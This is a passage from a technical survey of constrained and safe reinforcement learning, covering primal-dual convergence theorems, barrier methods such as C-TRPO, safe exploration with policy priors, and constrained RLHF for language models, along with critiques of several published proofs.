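The third column does not measure running time. The optimistic method, with a nominal 5 updates, has the worst constant of those with an available formula. Ding and colleagues prove that its distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of $1+C$ per update. With 25 states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, uniform starts and a slack of 1, their formula makes $C$ smaller than $10^{-20}$, even with an unknown problem-dependent constant in it set to 1.

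### The coverage assumption

Coverage means that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Many proofs need it because they bound the average error over the states that one policy visits, then convert this into a bound over the states that matter to another policy. The conversion usually involves dividing by the smallest starting probability. Starting uniformly over a million states can therefore inflate a bound by a factor of a million. If a robot always starts from its charging dock, the smallest probability is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

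Lu and colleagues avoid the conversion by measuring the error in the worst state from the start. The contraction by $\gamma$ holds for the largest error over all states, and step 3 of the smoothness argument uses only that the shares of time a policy spends in each state add up to one.

They list the regularised method of Ding and colleagues among those that require coverage, but its theorem states no such assumption, and Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage. Their optimistic method does require coverage.

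Coverage still matters in practice, even though the theorem does not assume it. When action values are estimated, the bounds depend on the largest estimation error over every state and action. A system that learns only from its own runs has no data about states it never reaches, so it cannot keep that error small without some other way of exploring. The theorem therefore replaces a requirement on the starting distribution with a requirement for accurate value estimates. This is still progress, because a simulator or a good model can supply values for states in which real runs never start.

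### Optimistic updates

Regularisation damps oscillation by changing the problem. Optimistic methods leave the problem alone and change the gradient, using a guess at the next one in place of the current one. If $v_t=J_c(\pi_t)-d$ is the current excess over the limit, a simple optimistic multiplier update is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda\,(2v_t-v_{t-1}),$$

with zero as the minimum. The guess extends the latest trend in a straight line. If the excess has just fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, the guess for the next one is −0.02, so the multiplier starts to come down before the policy has become safe. An ordinary update would raise it further. The policy update uses the multiplier in the same way.

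Near the solution of the running example, with both step sizes at 0.6 and no regularisation, simultaneous plain updates double the distance to the solution about every 19 updates. Optimistic versions of both updates halve it about every 16 updates. They leave the solution unchanged, so there is no bias to correct.

*ReLOAD* applies this idea to constrained problems described by occupancy measures, in which the Lagrangian is linear in each player's variable. Its theorem guarantees that the occupancy measure and the multipliers converge together for step sizes between 0 and 1/2, but gives no rate. In one experiment, training against the final multipliers from the start performed worse than the full method, as the "scalarization fallacy" would predict.

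The optimistic method of Ding and colleagues updates the policy directly. Each round takes two steps from the same starting point. The first uses the previous round's gradient to predict the next policy and multiplier. The second computes the gradient at that prediction and uses it for the actual update. Both steps penalise squared Euclidean distance rather than KL divergence. The proof assumes that all optimal policies have the same state-visitation distribution, which fails if two equally good routes pass through different states.

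### Experiments

Ding and colleagues compared their regularised and optimistic methods with the natural policy gradient primal-dual method and with PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier using the size, sum and trend of past violations. The plain primal-dual method oscillated, and its final policy violated the constraint. The regularised method oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower reward than the optimistic method, which hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward of the four. PID Lagrangian was also smooth but ended far from the optimum.

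Lu and colleagues first tested dual descent with one inner update on the two-action problem where the plain primal-dual method had oscillated. This problem is the running example with the constraint written as a utility. The policy settled, and they describe its violation as converging to zero, although the formula above gives a violation of about 0.01 for their penalty weight of 0.01. The test does not assess tracking, because with a single state and $\alpha=1$, one inner update solves the inner problem exactly and the policy never lags.

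The other two tests have several states. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 21 states to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. In the other, it descends through 25 states to a treasure while avoiding two landmines, and its total discounted cost must stay below 0.01. Dual descent with one inner update reached a near-zero gap and violation without oscillating, and did so faster than five other last-iterate methods, including those of Ying and colleagues, Ding and colleagues and *ReLOAD*. It also needed less tuning. The researchers tried four settings for it and 75 for the regularised method of Ding and colleagues.

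These results support the algorithm more than the theorems. In the treasure problem, the theory requires a multiplier step size of at most $2\times10^{-7}$, and the smallest one tried was 500 times larger. The multiplier penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so even with the largest step size, it guarantees a contraction of less than half a per cent over the run of 950 updates. The multiplier probably converged because of the curvature that the entropy bonus gives the dual function, which the proof of the faster rate does not use. Both problems had uniform starting distributions, so coverage held and the experiments did not test the theorems' main advantage over earlier work. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks for future work.

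### Log-linear policies

The simplest alternative to a table of probabilities is a log-linear policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The inner update then needs a linear approximation to the action values, and the approximation error enters the tracking bound at every step.

Lu and colleagues obtain the same rate of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if the best linear approximation has an error of at most order $\varepsilon^4$ for every state and action, and the fitting procedure comes within order $\varepsilon^8$ of the smallest possible squared error. For a target error of 0.1, these tolerances are about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$. Reducing the approximation error requires better features, because more computation can reduce only the fitting error.

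They fit the values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, chosen from the features alone, so that the fit doesn't depend on which pairs the current policy visits. For $n$ features, at most $n(n+1)/2$ pairs are enough to keep the error everywhere within about $1+\sqrt n$ times that of the best approximation, apart from the fitting error. With 100 features, that is 5,050 pairs and a factor of 11. The same set works throughout training, even as the multiplier changes. But the method requires estimating the values of those particular pairs, which is easy in a simulator that can start from any state and hard on a physical robot.

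The $\varepsilon^8$ in the corresponding theorem of Ding and colleagues limits a mean squared error, so it amounts to an ordinary error of order $\varepsilon^4$. The gap between the two requirements is therefore smaller than it looks, although Lu and colleagues present theirs as an improvement. The real difference is where the error has to be small. The newer theorem requires this everywhere, while the older one averages the error over the states that an optimal policy visits, and its proof also needs the training data to represent those states well. For policies with more general parameters, Lu and colleagues cite a rate of $1/\varepsilon^4$ by Mondal and Aggarwal for a single constraint. That result assumes a well-behaved Fisher matrix, a condition that log-linear policies do not satisfy.

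## Keeping every intermediate policy safe: C-TRPO and safe starting policies

In the dual descent example, the first seven policies exceeded the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but might not be on a factory floor. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, distinguish safe exploration, where every policy used in training must meet the constraint, from safe convergence, where only the final one must. They consider safe convergence enough for training in simulation and for fine-tuning language models. A robot that learns by acting in the real world needs safe exploration.

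Safe exploration is impossible without some prior knowledge. Suppose one of two actions has a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 0, the limit on expected cost is 0.3, and the learner does not know which action is which. Any first policy takes one of the actions at least half the time. If that action is the one with a cost of 1, the expected cost is at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The learner therefore needs a policy already known to be safe, or a model good enough to find one.

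### A barrier in the objective

Given a safe start, a classic way to stay safe is to add a term to the objective that falls to minus infinity at the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses a logarithm, which in terms of costs means maximising

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

Its gradient is $\nabla J_r-\eta\,\nabla J_c/(d-J_c)$, so the push away from the limit grows as the margin $d-J_c$ shrinks. In the running example, the maximum is at $p=0.3-\eta$. With $\eta=0.05$, the policy settles at $p=0.25$, where the reward is a sixth below the maximum safe reward.

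A smaller $\eta$ reduces this bias but makes the step size harder to choose. With $\eta=0.01$, the gradient with respect to $p$ at $p=0.2$ is 0.9, and a step size of 0.12 takes the policy to 0.308, where the logarithm is undefined. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits each update to use at most half of a cautious estimate of the margin. Even with a perfect estimate, an update from $p=0.2$ can reach at most 0.25. The proof shows that when a margin is very small, the barrier outweighs the reward and pushes the policy back. With high probability, every policy the algorithm tries keeps a margin of at least a fixed multiple of $\eta$. Since this minimum does not shrink during training, the algorithm can fix its sample sizes in advance.

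### C-TRPO: a barrier in the divergence

Constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), introduced in *Embedding Safety into RL*, leaves the objective alone and changes the measure of distance. Write $m=d-J_c(\pi)$ for the new policy's margin and $m_k$ for the current one's. With a logarithmic barrier, the modified divergence is

$$D_C(\pi_k\|\pi)=\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)+\beta\Big(\frac{m_k}{m}-1-\log\frac{m_k}{m}\Big),$$

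where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence over the states that $\pi_k$ visits and $\beta$ sets the strength of the barrier. The second term is zero when the two margins are equal and goes to infinity as $m$ goes to zero. Each update maximises the predicted reward subject to $D_C(\pi_k\|\pi)\le\delta$. Every policy that meets this condition is strictly safe, so the update needs no separate cost constraint.

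In the running example, the starting policy has $p=0.2$, with $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$. An ordinary KL limit would allow $p$ to rise to 0.26 and then to about 0.325, which is unsafe. With exact costs, C-TRPO produces the following policies.

| Updates made | $p$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.294 | 0.006 |
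| 34 | 0.299 | 0.001 |

Near the limit, each C-TRPO update can use only about 13% of the remaining margin, so the policy approaches 0.3 without reaching it. CPO with exact costs would reach the limit in two updates. Setting $\beta=0.1$ speeds up C-TRPO by letting each update use about a third of the remaining margin.

With more parameters, the barrier mainly affects the direction of the step. For small steps, the modified divergence is quadratic in the parameter change, with the matrix

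$$H+\frac{\beta}{m_k^2}\,bb^{\top},$$

where $H$ is the Fisher matrix and $b$ the cost gradient, as before. The added term makes movement expensive only in directions that change the cost. Close to the limit, the policy therefore moves mostly along the edge of the safe set, whereas CPO's constraint has no effect until a step would cross it.

### Safety and convergence in continuous time

The two main theorems in *Embedding Safety into RL* concern the limit of infinitely small steps, in which training becomes a continuous flow. If the flow starts from a strictly safe policy, it stays safe, and its reward converges to that of the best safe policy. If several safe policies tie for the highest reward, the flow converges to the one closest to the starting policy under $D_C$.

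The running example shows why. The flow changes the slope of the function that generates the divergence at a rate given by the reward gradient, which here is 1. After time $t$,

$$\Big[\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+\frac{\beta}{0.3-p_t}\Big]-\Big[\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{\beta}{0.3-p_0}\Big]=t.$$

At $p=0.3$ the left-hand side would be infinite, so the policy cannot get there in finite time. But the left-hand side must also keep growing, which requires the margin to go to zero. For large $t$, the margin is about $\beta/t$, the same as a log-barrier method with weight $\eta=\beta/t$ would leave. The flow therefore behaves like a barrier method whose weight shrinks toward zero during training, which is why C-TRPO has no lasting bias.

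The general proof applies the same argument to occupancy measures, in which reward and cost are linear. It assumes exact gradients, a finite problem in which every policy visits every state, and a parameterisation that can represent every policy and, at every point, lets the gradient move the policy in any direction. A tabular softmax meets the conditions on the parameterisation, but an ordinary neural network generally does not. The theorem gives no convergence rate and does not cover steps of finite size.

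The practical algorithm differs from this ideal in several ways. It predicts the new policy's cost from old data, as CPO does, so the true cost can still exceed the limit. The bound on the gap between predicted and true cost has the same form as CPO's, with $\delta$ reduced by the amount the barrier term uses. The algorithm also reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence, and the experiments replaced $-\log x$ with $x\log x$. With both changes, the barrier term is finite at the edge of the safe set, where it equals $\beta m_k$. Once the margin $m_k$ is small compared with $\delta/\beta$, the barrier lets the predicted cost reach the limit but not exceed it.

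### Starting outside the safe set

The modified divergence is undefined for an unsafe policy. If training starts from one, or an estimation error produces one, C-TRPO takes recovery steps, as CPO does. If it returns to normal updates as soon as the policy is safe, the policy can get stuck at the edge of the safe set, because the barrier also slows movement away from the limit. With the table's settings, a policy with a margin of 0.001 can increase that margin by only about 16% per update.

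C-TRPO therefore continues the recovery until the cost is well below the limit. The experiments set this threshold at 80% of the limit, which would be $p=0.24$ in the running example. This rule does not account for all of the method's advantage over CPO. Across eight simulated-robot tasks, C-TRPO without the rule exceeded the limit by less in total than CPO with it. Noise in the cost estimates increased the excess.

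Milosevic, Müller and Scherf later dropped the requirement of safety during training in central path proximal policy optimisation (C3PO). It replaces the barrier with a penalty that is defined everywhere. If $\Delta_r(\pi)$ and $\Delta_c(\pi)$ are the predicted changes in reward and cost, each update maximises

$$\Delta_r(\pi)-\kappa\max\big(0,\ \Delta_c(\pi)-\min(m_k,\,w\,m_k)\big)$$

within a KL limit. For a safe policy, the penalty starts once the predicted cost has used a fraction $w$ of the margin. With $w=0.05$, the value in the experiments, a policy at $p=0.2$ can move to 0.205 without a penalty, and the margin takes 90 updates to fall from 0.1 to 0.001. For an unsafe policy, $m_k$ is negative and the minimum is $m_k$ itself, so the penalty applies until the predicted cost is back at the limit.

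Milosevic and colleagues prove that a large enough $\kappa$ gives the same update as a hard constraint. Let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier for that constraint. A policy that breaks the constraint by an amount $u$ can gain at most $\lambda^*u$ in predicted reward over the best policy that meets it, while the penalty subtracts $\kappa u$. If $\kappa>\lambda^*$, the policy that breaks the constraint therefore always scores lower. In the running example, this requires $\kappa>1$; with a smaller $\kappa$, the reward outweighs the penalty and the policy moves towards $p=1$. Increasing $\kappa$ gradually during training therefore allows unsafe exploration early on.

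This result covers one update at a time, and there is no theorem that the sequence converges. In the experiments, the final policies exceeded the limit on two of eight tasks.

Milosevic and colleagues also argue that staying well inside the safe set can improve the final reward. With a neural network, the edge of the safe set is curved, and a policy that reaches it early may get stuck at a poor local optimum. C3PO earned more reward overall than earlier penalty methods, but the training curves that illustrate the argument are hand-picked, and the comparison does not show that the earlier methods did worse because they reached the edge early.

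### Raising reward and lowering risk together

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) modifies the gradients so that one step improves both objectives, without a barrier or a multiplier. It replaces expected cost with a risk score between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the score is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation.

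Let $g$ be the direction that raises reward fastest and $h$ the direction that lowers risk fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g^+=g-\frac{g^{\top}h}{\|h\|^2}\,h,\qquad h^+=h-\frac{g^{\top}h}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

Any sum of these two modified directions with positive weights raises reward and lowers risk, to first order. For example, with $g=(1,0)$ and $h=(-1,1)$, adding the gradients gives $(0,1)$, which leaves the reward unchanged to first order. The modified directions are $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, and the method's weighted sum is about $(0.29,0.71)$, which improves both objectives. Hao and colleagues prove that if both objectives are smooth, a fixed step size improves both at any angle between the gradients, unless they are exactly opposed.

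With exact gradients and a condition that rules out poor local optima for risk, the risk also falls to within any chosen tolerance of its minimum after finitely many updates and stays there. The method then finds a policy at which no small change gives much more reward without adding risk. Policies before that point may be unsafe.

The method aims to minimise risk, so it does not use a permitted level of cost. In the running example the two gradients are exactly opposed, so the method only reduces risk, which drives $p$ towards 0. It is better suited to problems in which a system can do its task while avoiding harm almost entirely. In one such test, a simulated car had to brake before an obstacle. The trained policy stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, and its cost in braking effort and speed was about 1% above the optimum.

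### SOOPER: a conservative policy in reserve

If the limit applies to every state a system visits, the system has to start avoiding a dangerous state well before reaching it, just as a car moving at speed has to brake early. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) concludes that an exploring system needs a policy that would keep it safe indefinitely. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the same idea for a limit on total cost. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a cautious prior policy $\hat\pi$, obtained from a simulator or existing data, ready to take over at any moment.

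Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the run, $C_t$, to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come. It takes the proposed action $a_t$ only if

$$C_t+\gamma^t\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

and otherwise lets $\hat\pi$ choose. The forecast $\hat Q_c$ assumes that $\hat\pi$ acts from the next step on. To compute it, the algorithm simulates those steps with a learned model of the environment and adds an extra cost wherever the model is uncertain. As the model improves, the forecasts fall and the prior policy has to step in less often.

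The learner trains in simulated runs. A run ends when $\hat\pi$ would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward $\hat\pi$ would earn from there. This makes the problem unconstrained, and the learner does best by avoiding the takeover whenever it can safely earn more by continuing. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that expands the set of policies known to be safe.

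The theorems assume that

- the environment's dynamics are smooth, with known constants and Gaussian noise;
- the model's stated uncertainty contains the true dynamics with high probability;
- from every state, the prior policy incurs no more expected cost than the best safe policy would.

Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues state that with high probability every episode's policy has an expected cost within the limit. Their proof is by induction. If the cost so far plus the forecast is below the limit after one step, switching to $\hat\pi$ at the next step keeps the total below the limit.

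This argument works only when transitions are deterministic. The proof replaces the forecast at the state the system actually reaches with the average forecast over all the states it might have reached. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the prior policy never takes risks, and each risky action leads to a cost of 1 with probability 0.29. The rule allows the first risky action because its forecast is 0.29. If that action incurs no cost, the rule allows a second. Ignoring discounting, the expected total cost is 0.50 for up to two risky actions and 0.97 for up to ten.

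The algorithm would avoid this problem if it started from the prior policy's expected total cost and added the cost advantage of each action it takes, whether or not harm follows. By the performance difference identity, keeping that running total below the limit also keeps the expected cost below it. In the example, the second risky action would bring the total to 0.58, so the rule would reject it.

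The second theorem shows that the regret over $N$ episodes, relative to the best safe policy, is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could still reveal about the dynamics. Because $\Gamma$ also grows with $N$, the bound guarantees that the average regret per episode vanishes only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$, which requires very smooth dynamics.

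The proof splits the loss into a part from planning with an imperfect model and a part from using $\hat\pi$ unnecessarily. The bound on the second part is inversely proportional to the smallest gap between the limit and the cost the best policy would have if $\hat\pi$ took over from it. The analysis therefore assumes that the best policy stays strictly below the limit, unlike $p=0.3$ in the running example. If the prior policy has a higher cost than the third assumption allows, SOOPER converges only to the best policy from which $\hat\pi$ could always take over safely.

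Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued training with the correct dynamics. On all five tasks, SOOPER's measured costs stayed within the limit throughout, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed safe. It also stayed safe when it learned from camera images, and when the prior policy was learned from a fixed set of two million recorded steps. In the most realistic test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while staying within the cost limit. However, the experiments estimated uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, which does not guarantee that the true dynamics lie within the estimated range.

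### The price of staying safe

Besides a safe start, these methods need increasingly accurate cost estimates as the policy approaches the limit. If the standard error of the estimated cost has to be a quarter of the margin, the running example needs 256 runs at $p=0.2$ and about 33,000 at $p=0.29$, because the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin. The steps also get smaller near the limit, so the last part of the reward takes by far the most runs to gain. If even the safest known policy has little slack, training needs many runs and takes small steps from the start.

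Another approach accepts some violations at the beginning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* starts with an estimation phase in which policies may exceed the limit by a bounded amount. With high probability, every policy after that phase is safe, including the one the algorithm returns. The length of the phase grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of steps per run, so the approach is practical only for small problems.

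## Language models: constrained training with a KL penalty to a reference model

A developer can test a language model before releasing it, so an unsafe policy partway through training usually harms nobody, and the guarantee that matters is for the final policy. The problem is simpler than the robot problems in that each prompt is a separate decision, but harder because the number of possible responses to a prompt is enormous.

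### The optimum for a fixed multiplier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that already follows instructions, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and trains it to score well on a learned measure of what people prefer. The constrained version uses two learned scores for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$: a reward $R(x,y)$ for helpfulness and a cost $C(x,y)$ for harm. The task is to maximise

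$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

where the prompts come from a fixed distribution. In the KL-regularised updates of earlier sections, the penalty was for moving away from the previous policy, and it vanished once the policy stopped moving. Here the reference stays fixed, so the penalty is a permanent part of the objective. It discourages the model from drifting towards odd text that exploits errors in the learned scores.

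If a whole response counts as one action, the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive. The expected reward and cost are then linear in the response probabilities, so the safe set is convex, and the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave. The problem therefore has only one optimum.

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ the problem splits into one problem per prompt. Each has the same form as the KL-regularised update solved in the first section, with the reference model in place of the previous policy, $R-\lambda C$ in place of the advantage and $1/\beta$ as the step size. The solution is therefore

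$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In the running example, suppose the reference policy takes the risky action with probability 0.9 and $\beta=0.1$. The log-odds of that action are then $2.20+(1-\lambda)/0.1$, so $\lambda\approx1.30$ gives $p=0.3$.

Substituting $\pi_\lambda$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a dual function with one unknown per constraint:

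$$G(\lambda)=\lambda d+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The slope of the dual function is $d$ minus the expected cost of $\pi_\lambda$. Its curvature is the variance of the cost under $\pi_\lambda$, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. The function is therefore convex and smooth, and as long as costs vary, it has at most one minimum. The KL penalty thus has the same effect as the entropy bonus in dual descent, and a small $\beta$ likewise makes the policy sensitive to errors in the multiplier.

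### What changes with network weights

This convexity does not carry over to the parameters of a network. Suppose a model can either comply with a harmful request or refuse it using one of two wordings. One policy complies with probability 0.3, refuses with the first wording with probability 0.699 and refuses with the second with probability 0.001. Another policy swaps the probabilities of the two wordings. Both policies comply 30% of the time, and so does the policy obtained by averaging their probabilities. Averaging their softmax parameters instead produces a policy that complies 85% of the time, because each refusal's probability before normalisation is the geometric mean of 0.699 and 0.001, about 0.026.

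A network also shares its weights across prompts, so it may be unable to produce $\pi_\lambda$. The three families of methods that Li and colleagues distinguish differ mainly in this limitation.

### Three ways to find the multiplier

**Alternating updates.** The best-known example is the method of Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the labels. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful of two responses, $y_l$ the other, and $s$ a label that is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The loss for the pair is

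$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Comparisons alone would determine only differences in cost. The labels put the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, which gives the cost limit a meaning.

Training then alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, with a KL penalty to the reference model. The policy updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits each step by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. Dai and colleagues took Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. However, no theorem supports the method, and *Reinforcement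 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that it gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its constraint.

**One-shot dualisation.** Xinmeng Huang and colleagues (2024) first find the multiplier by minimising the dual function using the closed form. They then train the model once with that multiplier fixed, which avoids oscillation. The expectation inside $G$ is over responses from the reference model, so it is hard to estimate if safe responses are rare. If there is only one prompt and the reference model responds cautiously one time in a thousand, 500 samples have a 61% chance of containing no cautious response. In that case, the estimated dual function keeps falling as $\lambda$ rises and has no minimum.

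Botong Zhang and colleagues (2025) use dual descent, as in the section on final policies. They train the network almost to convergence for each multiplier, measure its cost, adjust the multiplier and train again. Li and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, and that the training problem for each multiplier is non-convex, so training solves it only approximately.

An example shows how the extra training can help. Suppose two prompts are equally common. Complying gives a reward of 1 on both, with a cost of 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Refusing gives zero reward and zero cost. The reference complies half the time, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the cost limit is 0.15. The multiplier is then 1.08, and the closed-form policy almost always complies with the first prompt and complies with the second 30% of the time.

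Suppose the network cannot distinguish the two prompts. Trained with the one-shot multiplier, it complies with probability 0.99 on both, and its expected cost is 0.49, more than three times the limit. The right multiplier for this network is 2.17, which lowers the probability of complying to 0.30 on both. The one-shot method cannot find this value because it calculates the multiplier from ideal distributions, but a method that measures the network's own cost can. The discrepancy should be smaller for real models, which are far more expressive, but the one-shot method has no step to correct it.

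### Four optimistic updates

Li and colleagues keep the cheap updates of the first family and try to stop the oscillation, which they had illustrated on the one-state problem with two actions. Their method makes optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier. Write $L(\pi,\lambda)$ for the Lagrangian, including the KL penalty to the reference model. Hats mark the actual policy and multiplier, and plain symbols mark predictions. Each round makes four updates:

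$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_t&=\arg\max_\pi\ L(\pi,\lambda_{t-1})-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi_t),\\
\lambda_t&=\max\big(0,\ \hat\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda(J_c(\pi_{t-1})-d)\big),\\
\hat\pi_{t+1}&=\arg\max_\pi\ L(\pi,\lambda_t)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi_t),\\
\hat\lambda_{t+1}&=\max\big(0,\ \hat\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda(J_c(\pi_t)-d)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines make the predictions, using the previous round's predictions as inputs. The last two return to the same starting point and take the real step, using the new predictions. Both policy updates have a closed form. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the new policy is proportional to

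$$\hat\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\eta\beta}}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\eta\beta}{1+\eta\beta}}\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))}{1+\eta\beta}\Big),$$

so each update also pulls the policy a little way back towards the reference.

When the policy is a neural network, the algorithm replaces the exact maximisations with natural gradient steps. Both steps start from the parameters of $\hat\pi_t$ and differ only in the multiplier, so they can use the same gradients of reward and cost. The algorithm needs only sampled responses from the predicted policy $\pi_t$, to measure its cost, whereas the optimistic method of Ding and colleagues, described earlier, also needs gradients at the predicted policy.

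### The geometric rate

Theorem 3.4 covers exact updates over all distributions. It assumes the Slater condition, scores no larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least some $p_{\min}>0$. With $m$ constraints, $\eta=1/(3\sqrt m R_{\max})$ and $\eta_\lambda$ half as large, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\ \le\ \text{constant}\times\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad \rho=\max\Big(\frac{3\sqrt m R_{\max}}{3\sqrt m R_{\max}+\beta},\ \frac{50}{63}\Big).$$

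This guarantee applies to the last iterate, which converges at a geometric rate with no remaining bias relative to the KL-penalised problem. For one constraint, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, $\rho$ is 0.984 and the bound halves every 42 updates. With $R_{\max}=10$, halving the bound takes about 416 updates.

The rate is not correct in general, because one inequality in the proof is false. With the constants that Li and colleagues choose, it states that any three numbers satisfy

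$$(a+b+c)^2\ \ge\ \tfrac14a^2-\tfrac1{12}b^2+\tfrac19c^2.$$

For $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=-1$, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is about 0.36. The proof needs this inequality to show that the error in the multiplier shrinks by a fixed factor at each update.

Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 in their own one-state problem gives a counterexample to the rate. The optimum is still $p=0.3$ with a multiplier of 1, and under the theorem the squared distance should fall by about 21% per update. But if the multiplier is 0.1 too low, the policy settles near $p=0.321$. The excess cost is then 0.021, so with a step size of 1/6 the multiplier recovers less than 4% of its error per update, and the squared distance falls by less than 8%. The actual rate depends on how much costs vary among the optimal policy's responses, which $\rho$ does not account for.

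The proof still establishes convergence, but it does not give a valid rate for the multiplier. The inequality before the faulty step bounds the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t)$ over all updates, averaged over prompts, by a constant. The individual terms must therefore go to zero, so the final policy approaches the optimum.

### The error neighbourhood for a network

Corollary 3.10 extends the theorem to policies with parameters. It assumes that each update misses the exact parameters by at most $\epsilon$ on average, and that log-probabilities change by at most $K$ per unit of parameter change. The bound then gains a term that does not shrink with training, at most $2/(1-\rho)$ times

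$$\Big(g+\big(\tfrac1\eta+\beta\big)\log\tfrac1{p_{\min}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2K\epsilon}{p_{\min}}}+\Big(\tfrac1\eta+\beta\Big)\Big(1+\frac1{p_{\min}}\Big)\frac{K\epsilon}{p_{\min}},$$

where $g$ is the largest size of the combined score. The final policy reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose radius depends on $\epsilon$.

The proof reuses the faulty inequality, and it has a second gap. It treats the set of policies that the network can represent as convex, but the stated assumption is only that the set of parameters is convex, which does not guarantee this. Suppose a model writes two-word responses by picking each word independently from the same distribution over "yes" and "no". Its only parameter is the log-odds of "yes", which can take any value in an interval, so the set of parameters is convex. One value almost always produces "yes yes" and another almost always produces "no no".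 The average of these two policies gives each of those responses about half the time, but no parameter value produces it, because with even odds half of the responses would be "yes no" or "no yes". The corollary is best read as a result about tables of probabilities with noisy updates.

### Can every response have positive probability?

The assumed lower bound $p_{\min}$ applies to the probability of a whole response, which can be extremely small even though a softmax gives every token a positive probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible responses, or about $10^{470}$. Their probabilities sum to one, so the least likely has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$.

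Whether this matters depends on where $p_{\min}$ enters the appendix of Li and colleagues.

- The contraction factor $\rho$ does not contain it.
- The bound on the optimal multiplier contains it only through a logarithm. That bound is $\frac2\xi\big(R_{\max}+\beta\log\frac1{p_{\min}}\big)$, and $\log(1/p_{\min})$ is about 1,082. With $R_{\max}=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bracket rises from 10 to 118.
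- The error neighbourhood contains a term proportional to $\epsilon/p_{\min}^2$, which is at least $10^{940}$ times $\epsilon$.

So for exact updates, the assumption has little effect on the guarantee, and the logarithm could be much smaller. The Slater argument depends only on the divergence of one cautious policy from the reference. If the reference refuses 1% of the time on every prompt, a policy that always refuses, with the same distribution of refusal wordings as the reference, has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6, instead of 1,082.

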